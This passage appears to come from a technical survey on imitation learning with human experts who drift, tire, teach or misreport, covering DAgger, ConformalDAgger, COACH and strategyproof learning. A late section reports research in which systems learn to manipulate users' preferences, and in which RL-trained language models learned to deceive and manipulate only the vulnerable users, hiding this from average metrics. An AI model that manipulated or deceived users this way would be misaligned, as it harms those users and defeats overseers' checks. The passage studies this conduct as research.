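where the sum covers all N rounds. Both terms are static regret. The left side uses the final expert's labels for every round, although the learner never saw them during the earlier rounds. The ordinary regret uses the labels the learner received.

The factor of 4 arises because the proof swaps one set of labels for the other twice, once for the learner's policies and once for the best single policy. Moving a label by a distance d changes its squared distance from any action by at most 2Ad.

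If A = 1 and the distance shrinks as 1/√i, the sum is about 2√N. The extra regret per round is then at most 0.74 after 100 rounds and 0.08 after 10,000, and this bound keeps falling towards zero. A person who practises may improve in roughly this way. Mou and colleagues simulate practice with a power law, in which the gap to the expert's final accuracy shrinks as a power of the number of items seen.

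If the distance stays at 0.1 until the last round, the theorem allows an extra 0.4 per round, however long training lasts. This is still the smaller of the two bounds for about the first 370 rounds, because a beginner's early labels are so far off.

The theorem overstates the permanent error. If every label is 0.1 too far to the right, a learner that copies them has a squared error of 0.01, but the theorem's bound is 0.4. If the labels fall on different sides of the final expert's labels, averaging may remove most of the error, but the bound doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the distances and not their direction.

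Low regret over all of training also doesn't mean that the last policy is up to date. If the expert's error in round i is 1/√i, always in the same direction, the labels in round 100 are off by 0.1, but the labels from all 100 rounds are off by an average of 0.19. A learner that weights all rounds equally therefore lags behind the expert.

Balakrishna and colleagues require the expert's labels to converge in every state for the extra term to vanish. But someone who practises ordinary grasps may never get better at freeing the arm from behind the shelf. The labels also only have to converge, not improve, so the theorem applies to a person who settles into a bad habit, although Balakrishna and colleagues say they also implicitly assume improvement.

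People learning a new interface are one motivation for this work, but the expert in the experiments was PETS, a planning algorithm that learns how its environment behaves. On two simulated tasks and a surgical robot, the learner kept up with the planner as it improved, and chose actions 20 to 80 times faster. PETS trained on the learner's own attempts, so it improved in the states where the learner needed labels, which may not happen with a person who practises the task alone.

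### Measuring a learner against a moving target

In the shelf example, static regret barely reflects DAgger's lag. Without noise, the best single position is 0.5, which gives a total squared error of 25 over the 100 rounds. DAgger's total is 25.4, all from the rounds after the change. Its static regret is therefore only 0.4, even though DAgger put the mug in the wrong place for half of training.

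Dynamic regret, which uses the best policy for each round instead, shows the lag:

dynamic regret = Σ ℓ_i(π_i) − Σ min_π ℓ_i(π)

In this example, the best policy for each round has no error, so DAgger's dynamic regret is 25.4. With a ten-round window, the regret is 3.9.

No algorithm can keep dynamic regret low for every possible expert. Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm*, give the example of a target that takes a new random value between −10 and 10 in each round. The learner's best guess is always 0, which gives an average squared error of about 33, while the best policy for each round has no error. Similarly, a robot cannot learn where to put a mug if its user picks a new random place every day, so the user has to tell it each time.

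Guarantees therefore depend on the total change V, the sum of the distances between the parameters of the best policies for successive rounds. For online gradient descent, which adjusts the policy a little after each round, Zinkevich proved in 2003 that dynamic regret is at most of order

√N · (1 + V)

This bound guarantees that the average regret per round approaches zero only if V grows more slowly than √N. If the person changes their mind once and V = 1, the average falls as 1/√N. If the best policy moves by 0.01 in every round, V is 0.01N and the bound grows faster than N, so it guarantees nothing. A person who changes their mind a few times and then settles meets the condition, but one whose standards keep changing may not.

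Even with a fixed expert, the best policy can change from round to round because the learner reaches different states. Lee and colleagues prove that the average dynamic regret can still fall as 1/N in this case if small changes in the policy lead to sufficiently small changes in the states it reaches. A changing expert also moves the best policy, and the learner can't reduce that movement by updating its policy more cautiously. Balakrishna and colleagues show that this adds the same 4A Σ d_i to the dynamic regret. The average dynamic regret still goes to zero if the expert converges and small policy changes have small effects.

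### Why a confident learner can miss the change

A learner that asks only when it is unsure may never detect that the person has changed their mind. The mug and table look the same in the camera image as before, so an ensemble's networks still agree on the rim grasp and SAGE's consistent models still fit the old answers. Neither learner asks, and neither gets a new label that contradicts its policy unless the person steps in.

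The learner can close this gap by also asking for labels at random steps, regardless of its confidence. If it asks at 2% of its steps and the change affects every state, the first contradicting label arrives after 50 steps on average, or half an attempt. If the change affects only the five steps of the grasp, it takes about 1,000 steps, or ten attempts.

### ConformalDAgger

*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) presents ConformalDAgger, a method in which the robot decides when to question the expert based on how often the expert has recently disagreed with it. The method adapts conformal prediction, a statistical technique that puts an interval around a prediction and adjusts the interval's width so that it contains the right answer a chosen share of the time.

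Suppose the arm proposes to move 1 cm to the right, with a tolerance of q = 0.3 cm on either side. If the person would move it between 0.7 and 1.3 cm, their action falls inside the interval. Any other action is a miss. When a label arrives at step t, the tolerance changes to

q_{t+1} = q_t + (g/p_t)(miss_t − α)

where miss_t is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, α is the target share of misses, g is a step size, and p_t is the probability of getting a label at that step. Without a label, the tolerance stays the same. Zhao and colleagues call this rule intermittent quantile tracking (IQT).

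With α = 0.1, g = 0.01 cm and a label at every step, each miss widens the tolerance by 0.009 cm and each hit narrows it by 0.001 cm. These changes cancel out when one label in ten is a miss. If labels arrive at only one step in five, each adjustment is five times as large, so the average change per step is the same.

ConformalDAgger uses the rule as follows:

1. The person demonstrates the task, and the robot learns a first policy.
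2. At each step of an attempt, the robot proposes an action and puts an interval around it, with separate tolerances on the two sides.
3. If the interval is larger than a threshold τ, the robot asks and the person acts. The person may also step in without a request.
4. Each of the person's actions updates the tolerances and enters the data.
5. After a set number of attempts, the robot retrains, and the tolerances return to their starting values.

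The size of the interval depends on recent misses and is the same in every state. A wide interval therefore indicates that the person has recently disagreed with the robot, but not in which states. After the person changes their preferred grasp, the robot may also ask for help on the way to the shelf, where the old policy is still right.

### What the coverage guarantee promises

The guarantee for IQT limits how far the share of misses can be from α, even if the expert changes in an arbitrary way. For constant g and p, the difference over n steps is at most

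(B/g + 1/p) / n

where B is the largest possible error. The limit applies to the average over the random arrival of labels. An unlucky run with no labels can do worse, since the tolerance then never changes.

With B = 1 cm, g = 0.01 cm and p = 0.2, the limit is 105/n. For an attempt of 100 steps that is 1.05, which is too high to guarantee anything. Because the tolerances reset, the robot also can't tighten the limit by accumulating steps over a long training period. A step size of 0.6 cm lowers the limit to 0.07 for 100 steps, but a large step size makes the interval jump. When Zhao and colleagues tested IQT on share prices with labels at one step in ten, the largest step size could produce much wider intervals. They acknowledge that the guarantee applies to the long run while robots work for limited periods, and they rely on experiments to show the method is useful.

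### Tests with a changing expert

In the main simulation, a robot carried a cup to a goal, and a formula supplied the expert's actions. There were 15 rounds of two attempts each, and the simulated expert also stepped in unasked at 20% of steps. When the goal moved in round 5, the share of steps with expert feedback rose at once from about 20% to 60% with ConformalDAgger but stayed near 30% with EnsembleDAgger. The expert's action fell outside ConformalDAgger's interval in at most 40% of cases, compared with up to 100% for EnsembleDAgger, which used an interval of three standard deviations. After retraining, ConformalDAgger's policy was also closer to the new expert.

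Asking more questions also replaced old labels faster, because the robot kept only the latest 300. If every attempt lasted its full 100 steps, feedback at 60% of steps would replace all the data in two and a half rounds, compared with five rounds at 30%. Some of ConformalDAgger's advantage may therefore come from the limited memory. If the robot kept all its old labels, detecting the change would help less.

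LazyDAgger also adapted to the new goal, but it needed more interventions. When the goal moved in three smaller steps, ConformalDAgger queried the expert more often than EnsembleDAgger only at the second step, but ConformalDAgger's policy still adapted faster on average. With a fixed expert, all the methods did about equally well.

Each method's results depend on its threshold for asking the expert. At a low threshold of 0.03, both ConformalDAgger and EnsembleDAgger detected the change, but they were already asking at 70–80% of steps beforehand. At 0.09, EnsembleDAgger missed the change. ConformalDAgger was fairly robust from 0.03 to 0.15, but at 0.18 and above it could fail to ask and had to rely on the expert stepping in.

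Zhao and colleagues also tested ConformalDAgger on a real robot arm that wiped a marker line off a whiteboard. A human expert operated the arm with a virtual-reality controller and gave 50 demonstrations with straight strokes. The robot then did the task 25 times before retraining. When the expert kept to straight strokes, natural variation in their movements widened the interval, but never enough to trigger a request for help. When the expert switched to a zigzag, ConformalDAgger triggered requests for about 35 steps of help in total, while SafeDAgger and EnsembleDAgger triggered only slightly more help than before. After retraining, ConformalDAgger's policy made a clearer zigzag than theirs.

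The test shows that the method can detect when a real person changes strategy. But the researchers arranged a large, sudden change, and they compared the final policies by how their strokes looked, not by how clean the board was. In the simulation, they also measured distance from the expert's actions and path. An interval that contains the expert's action doesn't show that the task went well, and an interval wide enough to contain every action would always contain the expert's.

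### When answers depend on the robot's mistakes

IQT also needs p, the probability of getting a label. Zhao and colleagues knew p because their interface prompted the human expert at random in 20% of cases. If a person responds equally often in all situations, a wrong value of p changes only the effective step size. The problem is more serious when the robot's mistakes make people respond more or less often.

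Suppose α = 0.1 and the engineers use a single value of p. If the person labels 50% of the misses and 10% of the hits, the labels contain too many misses, and the tolerance widens until the true share of misses is only about 2%. The robot asks more than it needs to. If a tired person instead skips hard cases and labels 10% of the misses and 50% of the hits, the tolerance settles where the true share of misses is 36%, although misses make up only 10% of the labels. The robot appears well calibrated but is wrong far more often than intended.

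ConformalDAgger also assumes that the person answers every question. If they stop answering, for example because of fatigue, the tolerance can't change, so a robot that has started asking would keep asking at every step. Engineers could reduce these requests by having the robot wait or bring in someone else when a question goes unanswered.

### How much people's preferences change

The best recent evidence that people's preferences change comes from moral choices rather than robot teaching. Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 participants who completed at least three of five sessions, each with 60 comparisons. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. Participants departed from their usual answer about 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when each patient had several advantages over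 the other.

The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session. Models from sessions further apart in time agreed less, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). In one test, neural networks trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least consistent people than for the 147 most consistent. In three of four comparisons, the error rate for the inconsistent group also rose with the number of questions since training. Drift would produce this pattern, though the sessions spanned only about two weeks.

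Many changed answers don't reflect a new preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot responses three days apart and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 73.9% when the original preference was strong and 58.6% when it was slight. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined cases in which one person gave different scores to identical chatbot exchanges. One annotator gave scores of 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the prompt. The paper classifies 32% of such cases as preferences people formed while answering, only one case (2%) as a genuine preference that had changed, and the rest as either answers with no real opinion behind them or artefacts of the measurement. The classification requires judgement, but it suggests that recent labels are often no more reliable than old ones.

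Sustained interests seem to continue more often than they fade. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) analysed 1,554 sustained patterns in people's online activity. In 77% of them, people kept returning to the same category, and in 13% their interest faded. A rule that discounts all old preferences would therefore discount many that people still hold.

Some parts of a person's judgement may be more stable than others. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) compares two sets of annotations that one expert reader made of three Sumerian myths, months apart. The reader divided the texts at much the same places but gave the segments different labels. Both sets went through much the same sequence of labels, but started one step apart. If someone teaching a robot changed in this way, comparing their labels one by one would exaggerate the change. The study had only one reader, so it can't show how common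 this is.

People may also revise their standards in response to the outputs they judge. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) reports this for people grading language model outputs. In such cases, the learner's outputs help cause the drift, a problem the next section covers.

### Discounting old preferences

*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) gives older comparisons less weight when training language models on human preferences. Ordinary methods model the probability that a person prefers response a to response b as σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is a hidden score for each response and σ converts the difference into a probability. Son and colleagues let r change over time, and they multiply the weight of each comparison by a factor γ for every time step since the person made it. At γ = 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in about 13 or 14 steps.

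Their analysis assumes only that the total change in the scores is limited, so the change can be sudden or gradual. Training without timestamps treats old preferences as random label noise, even though the errors all favour what people used to want. In experiments, the discount clearly outperformed ordinary training when preferences drifted and did equally well when they stayed the same. The researchers simulated drift by switching between automatic scoring models or between the opinions of different groups, so the results don't show which discount would suit a real person.

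*PEARL* (2026) is designed to forget selectively when only some preferences change. In one simulation, 75% of users reversed their preferences over the first three training epochs and then kept the new ones. Every method got worse during the change. By the tenth epoch, PEARL was 3.6 points ahead of a method that always chose the option that seemed best, because PEARL had kept trying other options while preferences were shifting. A learner meant to follow a changing person therefore has to use some of its questions to recheck what it has already learned.

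PEARL's developers did not test preferences that drift endlessly at a constant rate. They call such drift unrealistic because, they argue, preferences settle after a transition. If that is true of people who teach robots, V stays limited and low dynamic regret is achievable. However, their argument is about preferences, and an expert's standard of work can keep declining for as long as nobody checks it.

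### Can a detector tell drift from fatigue?

A detector that only counts disagreements can't distinguish drift from fatigue. Suppose a rested person's actions follow a bell curve centered on the arm's action, and the interval contains 90% of them. If the person gets tired and the standard deviation of their actions doubles, about 40% fall outside the interval. About 40% also fall outside if the person is alert but now aims 1.4 of the original standard deviations further to the right. ConformalDAgger would respond to both in the same way, by asking for help more often. That is right if the person has changed their mind, but if they are tired, it increases their workload and adds worse labels to the data.

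The direction of the misses helps distinguish a new target from random errors, because a new target produces misses mainly on one side and random errors produce them on both. ConformalDAgger keeps a separate tolerance for each side, so engineers could compare the two. The comparison fails if fatigue also pushes errors in one direction, for example when a tired person reacts late. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the same concern about chatbot ratings, because changes in the rater's condition may distort them systematically.

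The timing of a change can give clearer evidence of its cause. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled phrases from research papers in random order, with 80 hidden repeats each. One annotator marked 5.6% of recent items as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. Fatigue during a session would have produced a trend within the batches, so a change of standard between the two days is the better explanation. There were too few hidden repeats to confirm this. The annotator kept the same label on 67 of the 80 and changed only two to annoying.

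To test whether the arm's expert has changed, engineers can have them relabel the check states saved from early sessions, as long as the expert is well rested. With 20 such states, two possible actions and a 5% error rate on both occasions, an expert who hadn't changed would contradict about two of their old answers on average, and six or more only about 1% of the time. An expert who had changed their mind about 40% of the states would contradict six or more about 90% of the time. The test could easily miss a change that affects only the grasp, unless the saved states include enough grasps.

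If a person's new answers still differ from the old ones after rest, and stay consistent when the engineers repeat the questions, the person's policy has probably changed. The engineers can check whether a beginner has improved by using states with known right answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers training on human preferences, recommends such calibration tasks along with periodic audits. These tasks can't show whether a change in taste is an improvement, because matters of taste have no right answer.

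Keswani and colleagues found that even detailed records of people's choices can fail to show why those choices changed. The participants with the most stable answers based their decisions on fewer features of the patients in later sessions. They may have been saving effort, which would make their earlier choices the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favor the later ones. The researchers conclude that systems need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. Engineers training a robot could show the expert an early and a late label for the same state, without saying which is which, and ask which one the robot should follow and why.

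## Corrections that respond to the learner or try to steer it

A person's feedback can also change because the learner has changed. A teacher who praises a clumsy grasp in the first week may criticise the same grasp in the tenth, even though their goal has not changed. DAgger's guarantee does not cover this case, because it assumes that a label depends only on the state, not on the policy that reached it.

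### Praise that depends on earlier behaviour

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. In the first two runs, bad dogs crossed the green squares, alright dogs took a safe detour, and good dogs took the shortest safe route. In the third run, every dog took the safe detour. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (treats). The table shows their ratings of the first step of the third run.

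| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen worse praised the same step that the others criticized. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, possibly because they get tired. Fatigue can't explain this result, because every participant had rated only two short runs beforehand.

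MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that a rating measures the advantage of an action, which is how much better it is than the learner's usual behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the total it can expect if it follows that policy from s onward. Suppose three grasps are worth 0, 5 and 10. If the arm nearly always uses the worst grasp, the middle one has an advantage (Q − V) of about 5 and deserves praise. Once the arm nearly always uses the best grasp, the middle one's advantage falls to about −5. The best grasp's advantage is then about zero, so a trainer may stop praising it without having changed their mind about it.

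Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the rating f to adjust the policy's parameters θ after each action:

change in θ = α · f · ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

α is a step size, and the gradient ∇π(a | s) is the direction that makes the action more likely. Dividing by the action's probability stops frequent actions from gaining an edge merely because they collect more ratings. The method converges to a local optimum if the average rating equals Q(s, a) minus any amount that is the same for all actions in that state. A trainer who is equally harsh about every action therefore does no lasting damage.

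The dog experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. When the "alright" dog took its usual detour, the advantage was zero, but participants gave it a mean rating of −18.3. They may have rated everything harshly, which COACH tolerates, or they may have compared the detour with the best route. We can't tell which from the ratings of a single step.

MacGlashan and colleagues also trained a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. With COACH, it learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, an older method that treats ratings as fixed scores for actions, it learned only the three simpler ones. In one TAMER test, the trainer gave the robot many quick rewards for standing still near a ball, and later a single reward for doing it again. The single reward lowered the estimated score for standing still, so the robot drove off after being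 praised. The trainer was a co-author who deliberately used relative feedback, so the experiment shows what a skilled trainer can achieve, not what most people would do.

Ratings are therefore a poor way to check whether an expert has changed. If engineers show a saved clip again months later, a lower rating may mean only that the arm has improved since then. Asking for the right action avoids this problem, and people may also find it easier. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022), ten people rated a simulated learner's actions and ten others recommended actions. Those who recommended actions were more accurate, gave more advice per attempt and kept helping for longer. These results may not carry over to a robot arm, since the Berkeley students could not reliably name the movements they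 had just made.

### Easier targets

A teacher may also name an action that they know is not the best one, because the learner isn't ready for the best one. He, Daumé and Eisner (2012), in *Imitation Learning by Coaching*, turned this into a version of DAgger. In round i, the coach labels each state with the action that maximises

λ_i · score_i(s, a) − L(s, a)

where L(s, a) is the action's cost and the score measures how strongly the learner's current policy favours it. Suppose the best grasp has a cost of 0 and a score of 0.1, while an easier grasp has a cost of 0.2 and a score of 0.7. The coach teaches the easier grasp as long as λ_i is above one third. He and colleagues start at λ = 1 and divide it by about 2.7 each round, so in this example the coach would teach the easier grasp for two rounds and then switch, if the scores stayed the same.

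"Imitation Learning by Coaching" proves the same bound as for DAgger, except that it measures the learner's error against the coach's targets instead of the expert's actions. The paper describes this bound as lower because the coach's targets are easier. But the proof makes λ shrink until, after a fixed number of rounds, the coach's targets are the expert's actions. With as many rounds as the theorem requires, the easy rounds change the bound by at most a constant, which the O(1) term already absorbs. The theorem therefore shows that temporary coaching is safe, but the evidence that it helps comes from the experiments.

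In those experiments, a program chose which measurements to take, each at a cost, before it classified a radar signal, a digit or part of an image. The computed expert had access to the right class, so it made choices the learner could not predict. Coaching improved more steadily than DAgger and gave a better balance of accuracy and cost in almost all settings, although it still performed well below the expert.

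A human coach would have to judge what the learner can manage and remember to raise the standard. The theorem on converging supervisors implies that the regret per round from early easy targets becomes negligible as training continues. But if the coach never makes the targets harder, the learner learns only to meet the easy ones.

### Demonstrations meant to teach

People also act differently when they know someone is learning from them. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) asked some participants to perform a task on a grid and others to show it to a partner. In the first of two experiments, each with sixty people, participants walked to one of three possible goals. Those showing the task took the route that made the goal clearest in an average of 1.82 of three rounds, compared with 1.05 for those only doing it.

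In the second experiment, each colour of square was either safe or carried a points penalty. People who were showing went out of their way to cross several safe colours. On average, they returned to a square they had already visited 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the others. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which infers what a person is trying to achieve from how they act, estimated the hidden penalties more accurately from their demonstrations than from the others' actions.

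Detours that a person adds to teach the robot would be less helpful to a learner that copies actions than to one that infers the person's goal. If a person moves the gripper round the mug twice to show that the space is clear, an arm trained by behaviour cloning learns to circle the mug. The data also contain different actions for the same position, which looks like noise. Engineers who use behaviour cloning should therefore ask people to do the task normally, while those who infer goals can ask people to add movements that make the goal clearer.

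A learner could correct for teaching by assuming that every demonstration is a deliberate signal. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give an example in which a robot has to find out whether it may cross the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who is just walking takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while a person who is teaching always takes the grass. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees someone on the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes that people are just walking, gives a probability of two thirds that grass is forbidden. A pedagogic robot, which assumes that people are teaching, gives a probability of one. If people are just walking, the pedagogic robot is wrong a third of the times it sees someone on the pavement.

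They prove that, of the two possible mismatches, a literal robot with a teaching human always does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human. Let U be the payoff that human and robot share, H_0 and R_0 the literal human and robot, and H_1 and R_1 the pedagogic ones. Then

U(H_1, R_1) ≥ U(H_1, R_0) ≥ U(H_0, R_0) ≥ U(H_0, R_1)

The outer two inequalities hold because each robot responds as well as possible to the human it assumes. The middle one holds if people who try to teach a literal robot do no worse than people who don't try.

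On the human data from Ho and colleagues' second experiment, the literal robot inferred the costs at least as accurately as the pedagogic robot, even from people who were trying to teach, though its lead was not significant. Milli and Dragan found evidence that people vary in how much they teach, which reduces the pedagogic robot's accuracy more than the literal robot's. Estimating each person's tendency to teach made no difference. For most systems, reading demonstrations literally is safer.

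### Why a supervisor might exaggerate

All these teachers want the learner to succeed at a shared goal, but supervisors who disagree about the goal have a reason to misreport what they want. Suppose two people label where the arm should put the mug, from 0 at the left end of the shelf to 1 at the right. One wants 0.6 and the other 0.2. With a squared loss, DAgger settles on the average, 0.4. If the first person reports 1.0, the average becomes 0.6, which is what they want. The second person can respond by reporting 0, which brings the average to 0.5. Neither can then move the mug closer to where they want it, and it ends up further from the second person's choice than if both had been honest.

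Even a lone supervisor has a reason to exaggerate after changing their mind, because the learner averages the new labels with the old ones. If the supervisor asked for 0.2 in the first 50 rounds and now wants 0.6, labeling the next 50 rounds 0.6 moves the mug only to 0.4, while labeling them 1.0 moves it to 0.6. The supervisor has much less reason to exaggerate if the learner uses only the latest rounds.

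With three supervisors, the learner can use the median by minimising the absolute error instead of the squared error. If the supervisors want 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the median is 0.3. The third person gains nothing by reporting 1.0, because the median would still be 0.3, and a report below 0.3 would only move the mug further from where that person wants it. Moulin analysed this kind of rule in 1980.

The protection holds only if each person has one favourite position and likes other positions less the further they are from it on either side. Obstacles break this condition. Suppose one supervisor wants the arm to pass an obstacle on the left (−1), another wants it to pass on the right (+1), and a third wants no sideways movement (0), which leaves the arm stuck. The median is 0, but if the first supervisor would rather the arm go right than get stuck, they can report +1 and make the median +1.

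Each person also needs exactly one vote. If the learner pools all labels, someone who supplies more than half of them controls the median. Each label must also affect only the decision it is about, but in interactive imitation a false label can change which states the arm reaches next, and therefore which questions the other supervisors have to answer.

### Truthful learning from comparisons

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) extends the median to people who compare pairs of recorded attempts. Each person values an attempt by a weighted sum of known features, and the learner estimates the weights from the comparisons. The goal is the policy with the highest average value across all k people.

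One of their examples shows how a person can gain by lying. In a version recast for the arm, one grasp scores 0.5 for speed and 0.5 for gentleness, and another scores 0.75 for speed and 0 for gentleness. One person cares only about speed and the other only about gentleness. If both are honest, the learner picks the balanced grasp, which is worth 0.5 to each. If the first person pretends to dislike gentleness as much as they like speed, the fast grasp appears to have the higher total. The learner then picks it, which gives the first person 0.75 and the second person 0. In the worst case, a single strategic person can make an existing method's policy almost arbitrarily bad.

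Without further assumptions, any fully truthful method, meaning one in which supervisors gain nothing by lying, can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable value, where k is the number of supervisors. With three supervisors, that is a third. The proof uses a classic voting theorem that a truthful rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that policies can combine the features in any proportion within fixed ranges. For the arm, speed must not come at the expense of gentleness. Their method takes the median weight for each feature, allows for uncertainty in the estimates and chooses the policy with the best worst case. With d features and n comparisons per person, nobody can gain more than an amount of order √(d/n) by lying, provided that the comparisons cover the whole range of possible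 policies. The policy's shortfall is at most of order

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

up to logarithmic factors and a factor for how well the data cover the best policy. With four features, the first term is above 1 for three supervisors and falls to 0.1 only with 400. The guarantee therefore suits a large pool of chatbot raters better than a robotics team.

### Experts who want influence

Other work assumes experts care how much the learner trusts them. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) studies forecasters who predict a series of yes-or-no events. The learner gives each forecaster a weight and lowers it according to their errors.

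If the error is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, forecasters can lower their expected error by misreporting their beliefs. A forecaster who believes that rain has a 49% chance expects an error of 0.4998 from saying so and 0.49 from forecasting 0%. With squared error, the honest forecast has the lowest expected error. Absolute error discourages exaggeration in the mug example because the loss there measures how far the learner is from people's labels, not how far people's forecasts are from an event that nobody controls. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that with selfish experts and absolute error, no natural algorithm can bring the average regret to zero.

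Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, point out that experts care about their weight relative to others'. Squared error then no longer guarantees honesty under the standard algorithm. When the other experts are wrong, the total weight falls and each unit of one's own weight buys a larger share, so it pays to shade the forecast towards the outcome that would embarrass the others. Their remedy updates each share w_i directly:

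new w_i = w_i · (1 − c(ℓ_i − ℓ̄))

where c is a step size, ℓ_i is the expert's loss and ℓ̄ is the weighted average loss. The shares always add up to 1, and each falls in a straight line as the expert's own loss rises. Experts who want the largest expected share therefore minimise their expected loss, which means being honest. The paper *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) uses the same linear principle for learners that see only one expert's forecast per round.

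For k experts and N rounds, the regret is at most 2√(N ln k). With three experts and 1,000 rounds, that is 66, or 0.07 per round. Requiring truthfulness adds almost no regret here, but the result applies only to experts who think one round ahead. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) gives the first method that keeps far-sighted experts honest and whose average regret still goes to zero. It requires each expert to believe that the rounds are independent. Approximate honesty is easier to achieve. According to *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023), earlier work showed that under one standard algorithm, experts have no reason to report anything more than about 1/√N away from their true beliefs.

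| Work | What people report | What they want | Covers sequential control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median rule | One preferred value | A result near their own choice | No, single decisions |
| Roughgarden and Schrijvers | Forecasts | A high weight | No, prediction |
| Freeman and colleagues | Forecasts | A large share next round | No, prediction |
| Komiyama and colleagues | Forecasts | Selection in any later round | No, prediction |
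| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Comparisons of attempts | A policy that suits them | Yes, but only with attempts fixed in advance |

The forecasting methods also require knowing the outcome of each forecast. A weather service can later check whether it rained, but in DAgger the only source for the correct arm movement is the expert whose honesty is in question.

All these results are about what self-interested people would do. Roughgarden and Schrijvers cite weather forecasters as evidence that experts do misreport. The forecasters announce a 5% chance of rain as 25% because the public dislikes being surprised by rain, so they are trying to please an audience rather than influence an algorithm. For a robot with one or two supervisors who share a goal, lies are a smaller worry than the honest mistakes in earlier sections. Lies become more likely when colleagues disagree about how the robot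 should work, or when people's pay depends on how much the learner relies on them.

### When the learner changes what people want

The learner can also influence the person. Suppose someone wants the mug at 0.6, but the arm keeps putting it at 0.5. After a month they are used to 0.5 and label it as correct, so the disagreement falls to zero even though the arm has learned nothing.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models tasks in which a system's actions can change how a person evaluates them. In its main example, a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who at first rates this at −100. Exposure makes him a believer, and he then rates more of it at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead, because the later ratings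 outweigh the first.

A shorter planning horizon removes this incentive but can create others. Clickbait, for example, pays off at once and costs the user's trust only later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement should count, and all of them have flaws:

- If only Bob's initial preferences count, the system leaves him alone, but it would keep him a believer if he had started as one.
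- If only his final preferences count, the system has a free hand to manipulate him.
- If every version of Bob must prefer the system's behaviour to its doing nothing, then in this example it may only do nothing.

DAgger doesn't have the incentive in Bob's example. It fits the labels it already has and never chooses a policy for its effect on later labels, so any influence on them is accidental. RLIF is more exposed because it learns to avoid human takeovers, and a policy that lulls the supervisor or wears them down would earn the same reward as one that drives well. As long as rewards stop at the end of each attempt, only effects within that attempt can increase the reward. An engineer who compares versions by their number of takeovers over several weeks would bring back the longer-term incentive.

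Experimental evidence shows that learning systems can find such strategies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved well with everyone else, which makes the problem hard to notice in average results. Because the researchers programmed the users' weaknesses, the experiment doesn't measure how easily real people change.

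Most of the evidence about people comes from outside machine learning. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews studies in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mainly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. The wording of a question can also shape the answer, as when people favour a medical treatment more after hearing its survival rate than after hearing the equivalent death rate. For the arm, the question "rim or handle?" may therefore create a preference in someone who had none. The people in the previous section who revised their standards while grading a language model's outputs are a closer parallel, although nobody had trained that model to change their standards.

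Kanwal and Tran accept that some influence is unavoidable, and argue that designers should limit it and ask whether people endorse the changes on reflection. Limiting influence requires a way to measure it. Carroll and colleagues define influence as a departure from how a person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. Engineers could approximate this by having two groups of people label the same saved states twice, a month apart, with only one group supervising the arm in between. If only that group's labels move towards the arm's usual behaviour, the arm has probably changed what its supervisors ask for.

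## Pooling experts and checking corrections against results

When only one person has labelled a state, engineers have little to check the label against. They can ask other people to label the same state, or let the robot act and see whether the task succeeds.

### Asking three people

Suppose three people each choose between two actions for the same state, and each errs independently with probability η = 0.2. The majority is wrong if all three err or if exactly two do:

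η³ + 3η²(1 − η) = 0.008 + 0.096 = 0.104

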